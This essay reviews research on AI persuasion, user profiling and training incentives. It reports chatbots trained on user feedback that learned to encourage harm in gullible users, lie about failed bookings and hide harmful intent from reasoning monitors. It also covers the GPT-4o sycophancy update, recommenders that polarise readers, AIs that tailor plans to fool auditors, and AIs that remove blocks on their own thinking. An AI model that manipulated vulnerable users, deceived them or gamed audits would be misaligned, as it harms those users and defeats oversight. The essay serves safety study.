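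In the second study, participants rated the persuasiveness of the AI's posts on a seven-point scale. They gave its tailored posts 4.93, its generic posts 4.94 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. Correct tailoring therefore added nothing, while wrong tailoring made the posts less persuasive. Without the generic posts, the study would have seemed to show a clear advantage for matching posts to readers.

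### The largest test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested personalization on a much larger scale. In the study, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the positions from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of control groups that had no such conversation.

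They personalized the models in three ways. The simplest was to put the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it in the prompt. They also fine-tuned models on successful conversations that included this information and nine other facts about the person, such as age and political party. Finally, they trained a reward model to predict from all this information which of several possible replies would change the person's mind most, and had the AI send that reply.

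On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. None of the three methods added more than one point. Other changes made more difference:

| Change to the AI | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
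| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

The most persuasive models made many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so the personal information added about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. An AI can therefore mislead many people while giving them all the same arguments.

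The small average gain is limited evidence about user models, because the models given no personal information still got some from the conversation. If someone explained in her second message why she opposed a policy, even the "generic" model could respond to her reasons. The 0.43 points measure only what the researchers' extra information added, not the effect of all the information the model had about each person.

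An average can also hide large effects on a few people. If personal information moved one person in fifty by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would still be 0.43 points. Hackenburg and colleagues did not report such a pattern, but we would expect it if only a few people have a serious weakness that bears on the subject and most have none.

Current models persuade well even by professional standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers changed attitudes by 6.9 points, and the AI changed them by 5.9 points more. The AI was also better at getting people to give real money to charity.

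### Pressure without a profile

An AI can put pressure on people without knowing their weaknesses, although the usual worry about user models is that they help an AI exploit those weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind evaluation of this in Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In half of these conversations, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the rest, it was instructed not to deceive people.

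In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when not. But the two versions were about equally effective there. Both changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. In the investment task, both led more people to stake a bonus on the strategy they had chosen. In the supplement task, neither had a significant effect on behaviour, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already held.

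Manipulative tactics were therefore not a reliable sign of success, and results from one subject did not carry over to another. Results also differed between countries, with most comparisons showing a gap between India and the other two. The evaluation varied the model's instructions but not what it knew about people, so we can't tell from it whether a profile would have made the tactics work better. The results do mean that an AI would still have other ways to influence a user if her profile were deleted.

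### Signals the user does not know she is sending

A profile describes what is usually true of someone, while a sensor can show how they are reacting now. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and discussed four of their opinions with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against them. In half the conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Participants did not learn about this until halfway through.

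Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all conversations, the signals were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved towards its position in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

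This is a much larger effect than Hackenburg and colleagues found for profiles, but the signals may not have caused it. When the model received the signals, it also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt, which it didn't get otherwise. The instructions alone might have made it argue differently, and its replies did contain fewer questions when sensing was on. A better control would give the model the same instructions with another person's heartbeat.

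A preliminary test by Wei and colleagues suggests that a model adapts to emotion far more often when it has both the emotional signals and an instruction to use them. Judges saw signs of adaptation in 99.6% of cases with both, 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8% with the signals alone. But the judges were looking for a visible change in the replies and did not check whether the model had read the emotion correctly.

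After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage of the signals shrank to 0.33 points. The amount their opinions shifted did not clearly change. Telling people about the sensing may therefore affect how they judge a persuader more than how much it changes their opinions. However, everyone learned at the same point in the session, so fatigue or practice could also explain the drop in ratings. One participant who knew about the sensing still couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

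### Five days of advice

Unlike these experiments, a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues followed people's relationship with an AI. It compared a chatbot with memory and one with survey data against one with neither. The chatbots' task was to give relationship advice, so the trial measured influence that arises without any instruction to persuade.

Most changes happened in all three groups. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.19 standard deviations per session, or about 0.76 between the first session and the fifth. They also described their conversations as increasingly intimate. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure, but no group spent the five days without a chatbot, so answering the same questions every day may have contributed.

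The table shows how the personalized groups differed from the group without personalization, again in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, and "n.s." marks a non-significant one for which the researchers gave no figure.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, average over five days | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Willingness to follow its advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
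| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.17* | +0.10 |
| Personal details shared, average over five days | +0.25 | n.s. |
| Comfort asking a human expert for advice | n.s. | +0.29* |
| Belief that asking chatbots for advice is acceptable | −0.23* | −0.16* |
| Regret about sharing information | +0.08 | +0.13 |

Personalization did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept its impossible suggestions for new uses of a household object. In the survey group, the gap caused by early reluctance to follow its advice roughly halved by the fifth day. Memory may have made people more open to plausible suggestions, but the researchers did not plan that comparison in advance or correct it for the number of tests they ran. The same is true of the results on following advice and on what people consider acceptable.

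The number of personal details people shared rose about 60% faster when the assistant had memory than when it wasn't personalized, although both groups reported disclosing similar amounts. This could lead to a cycle in which people share more with an assistant that remembers more, which gives it more to remember. The evidence for this is weak, because the average difference over the five days fell just short of statistical significance.

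People in the survey group also stayed more willing to consult other people, while those in the other two groups became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a file of survey answers feels like a machine, while one that recalls earlier conversations feels more like a person and so replaces people more easily. That would not explain why the group whose chatbot had no memory showed the same decline. An earlier trial they summarise found that giving the chatbot access to past chats had no effect on wellbeing but led people to see it as more of a friend and less of a tool.

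### Why the results differ

The studies conflict much less when we compare only tailored and generic messages. The gain from tailoring was uncertain in the debates and small but clear in the 707-issue experiment. It was significant for one of two products in Matz's last study and in one of two donation studies. These results are compatible with a modest average benefit that small studies sometimes miss.

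The strength of the generic message may explain some of the remaining variation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing an argument that suits the listener could matter more at that length than when a model can present twenty facts. But the donation posts were also very short, and tailoring them did not reliably help.

Tailoring and facts may also work best together. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a debating model that personalized its arguments did worse than a simple one, while a system that combined personalization with statistics did better. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that AI ads tailored to personality tied with human ones, while AI ads that used general techniques, such as appeals to authority, won 59.1% of comparisons with human ads. The study did not test tailored and general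 ads against each other.

The kind of information an AI has about the user matters too. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a topic with a version of GPT-5 that was either outgoing or reserved and either shared their opinion or opposed it. People found it more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality did little, and introverts trusted the reserved version less.

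An AI can't change someone's opinion by agreeing with it, but the trust it gains could make that person more receptive on another subject. Eder and colleagues did not test this. In the 707-issue experiment, the models knew each person's opinion and the reasons for it, but this knowledge did not have a large effect. None of the persuasion experiments gave an AI facts like the woman's debts or her fear of becoming depressed again, which would be directly relevant to a decision about a loan.

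Perhaps the models had useful information but had not learned to use it. This is plausible for those that had only a line about the user in their prompt, but less so for the models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on personal data, which still gained less than a point. However, that training used short conversations with strangers, so a model could not learn from it what works on one person over many months, as it might from that person's own feedback.

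### Stronger models and longer memories

The models that Hackenburg and colleagues personalized date from May 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. Their estimate of 1.59 points for a tenfold increase in computing is for persuasion in general, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of personal information grows as models improve. A stronger model might use facts that a weaker one fails to use. It might also infer the same facts from a few messages, in which case a stored profile would add less and deleting it would protect the user less.

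Experiments differ from real use even more in length of contact. Five sessions of 15 to 20 minutes come to less than two hours, while an assistant may talk to someone for years. It could learn which arguments have worked on her, and as its record grew, missing information would limit its tailoring less. In an experiment, the researchers choose the subject and the time, but an assistant that reads her messages could choose them itself and bring up the loan on the evening after her rent goes up.

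Repetition might add to the effect even without new information. One month after a single conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect on attitudes remained. Suppose that a monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. The total then approaches

$$10 + 4 + 1.6 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.4} \approx 16.7 \text{ points.}$$

On these assumptions, repetition increases the influence by two thirds, after which further repetition has no effect. The real increase could be higher if the assistant learns from each attempt, or lower if she starts to recognise what it is doing.

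Researchers can't ethically test the most worrying case, in which an AI uses a vulnerable person's weaknesses to push them into a harmful decision. The harmful-manipulation evaluation used invented funds and supplements for this reason. Companies that run assistants with memory could still compare users who have memory switched on with similar users who don't, and check after a year what they buy, whom they ask for advice and how much they disclose.

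## When does training reward an AI for exploiting its user?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for. But training can reward an AI for influencing its user without any such instruction, whenever its score depends on how the user reacts.

Suppose a company trains its assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The assistant can earn a better rating from a woman who wants to quit her job by giving her better advice, or by changing her, for example by soothing her worries about money until she is happy with worse advice. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the high rating, and the rating doesn't show which method the assistant used.

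A user model shows the assistant which change will work, since reassurance may win over one user and irritate another.

### Getting easier instructions

Yudkowsky's *User maximization* describes an AI that chooses actions to maximize the probability that it carries out its user's instructions. What a user asks for depends partly on what the AI says to her, so this AI may be less obedient than it sounds.

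Suppose the woman wants the assistant to find her a job that pays as much as her present one, and it has a 40% chance of managing this. If she asked it to rewrite her CV instead, it would succeed 99% of the time. If it has an 80% chance of talking her into the easier request, its overall chance of success rises from 40% to

$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.40 \approx 87\%.$$

Her instructions are a variable in the formula the AI maximizes, so the AI can gain by changing them. If the designer makes them a constant outside the formula, the AI gains nothing by talking her out of the job search, but it also gains nothing by responding when she really does change her mind.

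### Drawing the incentive

Causal influence diagrams make such incentives easier to find. Squares represent an AI's decisions, circles represent facts about the world, diamonds represent rewards, and arrows represent causes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use the arrows to identify which facts an AI may have an incentive to observe or control.

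Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw one for a system that recommends news and earns a reward for each click. Two of its paths lead from a recommendation to a reward:

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{click} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{user's interests} \to \text{later click} \to \text{reward}$$

An AI has an instrumental control incentive on anything that lies on a causal path from its decision to its reward. The designers of a news recommender want it to influence clicks by finding good articles. But the user's interests also lie on a path, so the recommender may be able to get more clicks by changing those interests, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. The causal diagram shows only that tampering is possible. Whether a recommender learns to do it depends on how much reward it would gain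 and how well it learns.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this by simulating a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. They assumed that articles from the opposing side push people further towards their own side, as some research on social media suggests.

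With left-wing users, the system learned to start with centrist and left-wing articles, which let it identify their politics. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and didn't use this strategy on centrists, since it couldn't polarize them. The system stored only counts of what it had shown and what the user had clicked on, but those counts were enough of a user model to choose which users to polarize.

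Showing the strong-left user some right-wing articles can increase her total clicks, as in this invented example. If the system shows her 30 left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. If it first shows her eight right-wing articles, and these raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing one from 40% to 60%, it can expect 0.8 clicks from those eight and 13.2 from the other 22, or 14 in total.

In the simulation, the gain from tampering was small. A simple baseline that recommended articles at random ten times, then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as much reward. The learning system still learned to tamper each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. Because they built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, the simulation shows that a system will exploit such an effect if it exists, but doesn't measure how strong the effect is in real readers.

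### Harming two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the same idea with chatbots. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. The simulated users rated its answers, training made highly rated answers more likely, and the cycle repeated. There were four settings:

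- In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them.
- In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings afterwards if they had tried it and enjoyed it.
- In the political setting, users rewarded agreement with their opinions.

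The model behaved well at first, except in some of its answers in the advice setting. Within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and endorsing extreme political views.

In reality, not every therapy user would reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues next made only some of them "gameable". The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of nearly identical conversations, changing the user's character traits changed the advice from appropriate to harmful. The model also learned to target gameable users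 whose descriptions did not say that they were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

This targeting depends on a user model. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 40 points and lowers anyone else's by 60. A chatbot that can't tell users apart would lose 58 points on average by encouraging everyone:

$$0.02 \times 40 - 0.98 \times 60 = -58.$$

Training would therefore teach it not to encourage users. But a chatbot that recognises the gameable 2% can encourage only them and gain 0.8 points on average. It doesn't need to be certain about them, because encouraging a user raises its expected reward whenever that user is more than 60% likely to be gameable.

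Williams and colleagues also argue that users reveal much more about themselves than the people whom companies pay to rate answers. A model usually knows nothing about the individual rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Why an average hides it

Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 200 are gameable. Before training, the gameable users give it an average rating of 50 out of 100, and the others give it 80. After training, it gives harmful encouragement to 180 of the gameable users, and that group's average rating rises to 90, while the others still give it 80. The overall average, which is the company's main measure, improves slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2.

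The average rate of harm isn't alarming either, at 1.8% across all users, although it is 90% among the gameable ones. If the company reviews one random conversation from each of 100 random users, it has about a 16% chance of seeing no harmful answers. A standard benchmark may find no harmful answers even with thousands of questions, because none of them come from someone who seems gullible.

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Models trained with only gameable users often scored no worse than the original model, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. To find the harm, a company would have to break down its results by type of user, so it would need to know which of its users are vulnerable.

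### Trying to train the harm away

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when this data made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. But it improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a company that relied on those tests might have believed it had solved the problem.

They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out training conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected answers as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini caught much of the bad behaviour, but the model still learned it from borderline cases that had passed.

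In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This tactic also avoided admitting the error, and is harder to detect than a lie.

When the researchers had a therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but anyone who monitored this model's reasoning for openly hostile plans would have found very few.

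Because the users were simulated, these experiments can't show how often real feedback would have this effect. Williams and colleagues argue that it would occur even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful answers. They repeated the training with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and again saw harmful behaviour increase, but all these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Work on measuring and detecting manipulation of vulnerable users has continued, for example in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

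### What happened with GPT-4o

OpenAI has trained a widely used model partly on real users' ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

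Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on a release, and it went ahead because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests.

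This is evidence that user ratings can push a real product towards pleasing people even when that is bad for them. It isn't evidence of targeting, since OpenAI did not report that the model treated vulnerable users differently. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a problem affecting only 2% of them would have reached 10 million people.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people later regret. However, training on long-term results also gives a system more time to be rewarded for changing its users, as the news recommender was.

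### Remedies that leave the knowledge in place

A developer could reduce these incentives by giving the AI less information about its users. Several groups have instead tried to change what the AI gains from influencing users, so that it can still use what it knows about them to help.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting the unwanted path out of the calculation. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's political beliefs might be an example. Let $Z_a$ be the delicate part as it would be after action $a$, and let $U$ be the total reward. An ordinary system chooses $a$ to maximize $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)]$. A path-specific one maximizes

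$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})],$$

where $\bar a$ is some default action. It gets credit for what its action achieves, but only as if the user's beliefs had developed as they would have by default. The designer can estimate this by simulating a policy that people trust, by assuming a natural rate of change, or simply by holding the beliefs fixed.

In the example of the strong-left reader, holding her interests fixed means assuming that every left-wing article has a 40% chance of a click. The plan that starts with eight right-wing articles is then worth 9.6 clicks instead of 14, so the system does better by showing her what she likes from the start, which is worth 12. If she becomes more interested in politics for some other reason, the system can still respond, because it always starts from her current interests.

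In a simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues found that this method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. The method removes the incentive to change people but doesn't prevent changes that are side effects. The designer also has to estimate what someone would have believed without the AI's influence, which is difficult outside a simulation.

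Another approach is to penalize the changes themselves. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a recommender to maximize the sum over time of

$$r(u_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u_t^{\text{nat}}).$$

Each term measures how well the chosen items suit a set of preferences: the user's current ones ($u_t$), her original ones ($u_0$), and those she would have developed with random recommendations ($u_t^{\text{nat}}$), which stand in for natural change. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count. A system scores badly on those two terms if it has shifted her preferences far from where they began or would naturally have gone. The table shows scores from a simulation with equal weights.

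| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term system satisfied the preferences it had helped create but served users' initial preferences very badly. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%, so a company that earns money from engagement would have to give up some revenue. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a simulation in which manipulation would be rewarded. Their method also needs a model of what each user prefers and how those preferences would change, so it may require more knowledge about users than the original product did.

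The simplest remedy is short-horizon training, in which each action earns credit only for its immediate reward:

$$\max_{a_t} \mathbb{E}[R_t].$$

With the strong-left reader, the system loses 2.4 clicks by showing the eight right-wing articles and regains only 0.2 with each later article, so a system that looks ahead 20 articles or fewer gains nothing from the plan. But such a system also can't make useful plans over a longer period. *MONA* (2025) adds an overseer's approval to the immediate reward $r^I$, so that the AI maximizes $r^I + r^A$ at each step, where $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The AI then has a reason to take a first step if the overseer can see its benefit, but not if the step helps only through a scheme the overseer doesn't understand.

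A short horizon doesn't remove every incentive to exploit the user, though. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. Short-term reward favors clickbait, whereas a system trained on long-term reward would learn to avoid it. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained also learned to manipulate people in conversations of only one or two exchanges. And if the user is the overseer, flattery may still win her approval.

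### Which changes are legitimate?

All these remedies require deciding which changes in a person an AI may seek, or at least which ones to guard against. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order her a burger. If the assistant serves her original preferences, it overrides her later ones, but if it serves the later ones, it has a reason to soothe her health worries, because that would make her easier to satisfy.

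Holding preferences fixed can also preserve bad ones. If someone already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, an AI that serves his original preferences should keep giving him conspiracy theories, and even try to restore his belief if he begins to doubt them. Fixed preferences can also conflict with the purpose of a therapy or teaching chatbot, which is useful largely because it changes people.

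Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count, and find that each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious is based on a condition they call unambiguous desirability. It lets the AI follow a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person that could result, $\theta$, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

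$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

If the believer and the sceptic he might become disagree enough, the only policy left is to do nothing.

The mathematics can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because it describes what someone wants before and after a change but not how the change came about. Both could appear in the diagram as the same arrow from the assistant's advice to the user's preferences. Someone has to judge which one occurred, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice.

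### Hiding things from someone whose goals it shares

Even an AI that wants exactly what its user wants, as it does in an assistance game, sometimes does best by hiding information from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They study games in which neither player sees everything, and say that the AI interferes if it takes an action that shows the user less than an otherwise equivalent one would have. They find three reasons for the AI to interfere.

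An assistant may hide information from its user because it knows something that it can't tell her. In one example, a programmer lists the available versions of a piece of software, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her computer. If it can't send her a message, its best move is to hide the versions that won't work. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer has this reason to hide information if it can communicate freely with her, or if it knows nothing that she doesn't. And if she knows how the assistant filters the list, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one.

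The assistant may also hide information from the user to learn about her. Suppose it will later have to choose between two types of computer for her, but both computers on offer today are the same type. If it makes one look like the other type, it can see which she picks, update its user model, and use that knowledge in later decisions. It would not need to mislead her if she and the assistant could communicate freely, because she could tell it her preference.

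The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two options is better, by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of error in which a person chooses the better option with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference she expects. If the assistant shows her the exact difference, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when it is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, and gains 3.86 points on average. If it tells her only which option is better, she expects a difference of 4, chooses correctly 98% of the time, and gains 3.93 on average. The assistant helps her by leaving out the detail, even though it could have told her everything it knows.

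These proofs concern ideal assistants in simple games, and real communication takes time and can fail. But the proofs make it harder to judge an assistant by what it hides. An assistant that knows the woman feels overwhelmed might show her only five of forty vacancies to help her choose better, or because its maker earns a commission on those five. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they withhold information and let users override that choice. Here, the assistant could simply say that there are 35 more vacancies and include a button to show them.

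## Should an AI be kept from modelling people in detail?

If an AI keeps its knowledge of people, its users depend on the designer having got the AI's incentives right. Some AI safety researchers have therefore considered building AI that understands machines, molecules or mathematics very well but people only crudely. They mostly want to withhold a human model (knowledge of people in general) from very capable future systems, but some of their arguments also apply to what an assistant knows about one user.

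### The behaviorist genie

In AI safety writing, a genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks set by its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI safety website Arbital, describes Yudkowsky's idea of a genie that may model minds only through an approved class of models. The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's time, who avoided discussing what happens inside the mind.

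The entry doesn't specify the approved class. A genie that plans railways might be allowed to predict that most commuters take the fastest route, but not to work out which argument would win over a hesitant transport minister. An AI that can't predict how its programmers will react can't easily plan to deceive them, but it could still be extremely good at designing technology.

To build one, designers would need a reliable way to detect whenever the AI starts to model a person, even indirectly by modelling something people partly affect, such as traffic or rents. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it, but Arbital warns that this would take constant vigilance if the AI proposed a new one every second. At that rate, if each check took a minute, 60 people would have to be checking at any moment.

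The entry also makes an exception for a genie that needs a more sophisticated model of its programmers' intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them. It is hard to see where to draw that line. If the genie knows that a programmer is in a hurry, it can interpret "a quick fix" correctly, but it can also predict that she won't read a long document to the end, and could use that to manipulate her.

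Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, doubted in a comment on Arbital that the idea deserved much attention yet. He wrote that he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety, and he doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

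### Why excluded knowledge comes back

The genie needs an epistemic exclusion, which is a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks how to build an AI that doesn't know what is in your basement but predicts everything else in the world very well.

The basement affects things the AI is allowed to know about. A freezer down there, for example, raises your electricity bill and slightly warms the kitchen floor. The AI can predict both more accurately by assuming a hidden heat source that uses 50 watts. This assumption serves the same purpose as a model of the basement, though it technically isn't one.

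His other example is a very good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is a prime number. It isn't enough to delete the answer from the mathematician's memory, because anyone who multiplies 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 will find it again. Forbidding that calculation leaves "casting out nines", a method that checks a number by adding up its digits. It works because 10 and 100 are each one more than a multiple of nine:

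$$333 = 3(99+1) + 3(9+1) + 3 = 9 \times 36 + (3+3+3).$$

The digits of 333 add up to nine, so it is divisible by nine and can't be prime. A mathematician who had found 78 other primes below 400, and then read that there are only 78, would also know that 333 isn't prime. To block every way of working this out, the designer would have to damage ordinary arithmetic.

Facts about people are connected to even more of what an AI needs to know. Suppose an assistant is not allowed to represent that a user is depressed. It could still learn that she prefers short answers, late appointments and gentle wording, and group these facts under a label of its own. It would then treat her exactly as it would treat someone it knew to be depressed, but a search of its memory for "depression" would find nothing.

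Yudkowsky accepts that an imperfect exclusion may be good enough in practice. The designer can tolerate some error in the AI's other predictions and some knowledge of the basement. If the AI's estimate of the electricity bill can be slightly less accurate, it has less need to consider the hidden heat source. The loss in performance depends on how closely the excluded subject is connected to the task. Ignorance of human psychology would have little effect on an AI designing a transistor, but would make it much worse at advising someone about her career.

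An exclusion must also keep working as the AI becomes more capable. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an AI that notices a block in its own thinking. It can't tell whether its makers or an attacker put the block there, so it removes the block to find out. This scenario, in which the forbidden subject is alien superintelligences, is very speculative and the only one the post offers. But a more ordinary version is plausible, because an AI has a reason to work around an exclusion that makes it worse at its task.

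### An audit that the AI can prepare for

The fullest case for avoiding human models is *Thoughts on Human Models*, which Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2019. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge results, such as checking whether a plan looks good in the time available. An AI trained on human judgements learns about these procedures.

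Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking plans with arguments and statistics to support them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the developers should trust it more with the real city if it doesn't model people. A system that knows only about transport can make a plan look good mainly by making it good, whereas a system that also knows what impresses planners can tailor the plan to impress them.

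Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of an AI's plans are good, and auditors approve 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. The chance that an approved plan is good is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 90\%.$$

If the AI can make its bad plans so persuasive that auditors approve 80% of them, the chance that an approved plan is good falls to 53%. Modelling people might also improve the plans, since it helps to know what passengers want. But even if this raised the share of good plans to 80%, an approved plan would be good only 82% of the time. The city would get better plans on average but would be worse at catching the bad ones.

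Kumar and Garrabrant express this in terms of mutual information. If an AI uses a model of humans, its output shares more information with the auditors' judgement, so the audit is less independent. They compare such an AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah of DeepMind compares human approval to the test set in machine learning, the data that developers keep out of training so they can measure performance fairly.

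Leaving out the human model doesn't fully solve the problem. When auditors reject a plan, the developers change the AI and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a version whose mistakes the auditors can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker, because it acts only once per audit, while an AI with a human model can aim for approval every time it considers a plan.

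Shah thinks the loss of independence matters much less than whether the AI has the right aims. He also points out that a plan can't match people's preferences unless it contains some information about them. So no useful audit is completely independent, but an AI can know that passengers dislike changing trains without knowing how tired planners read a report.

### Bugs that know what people want

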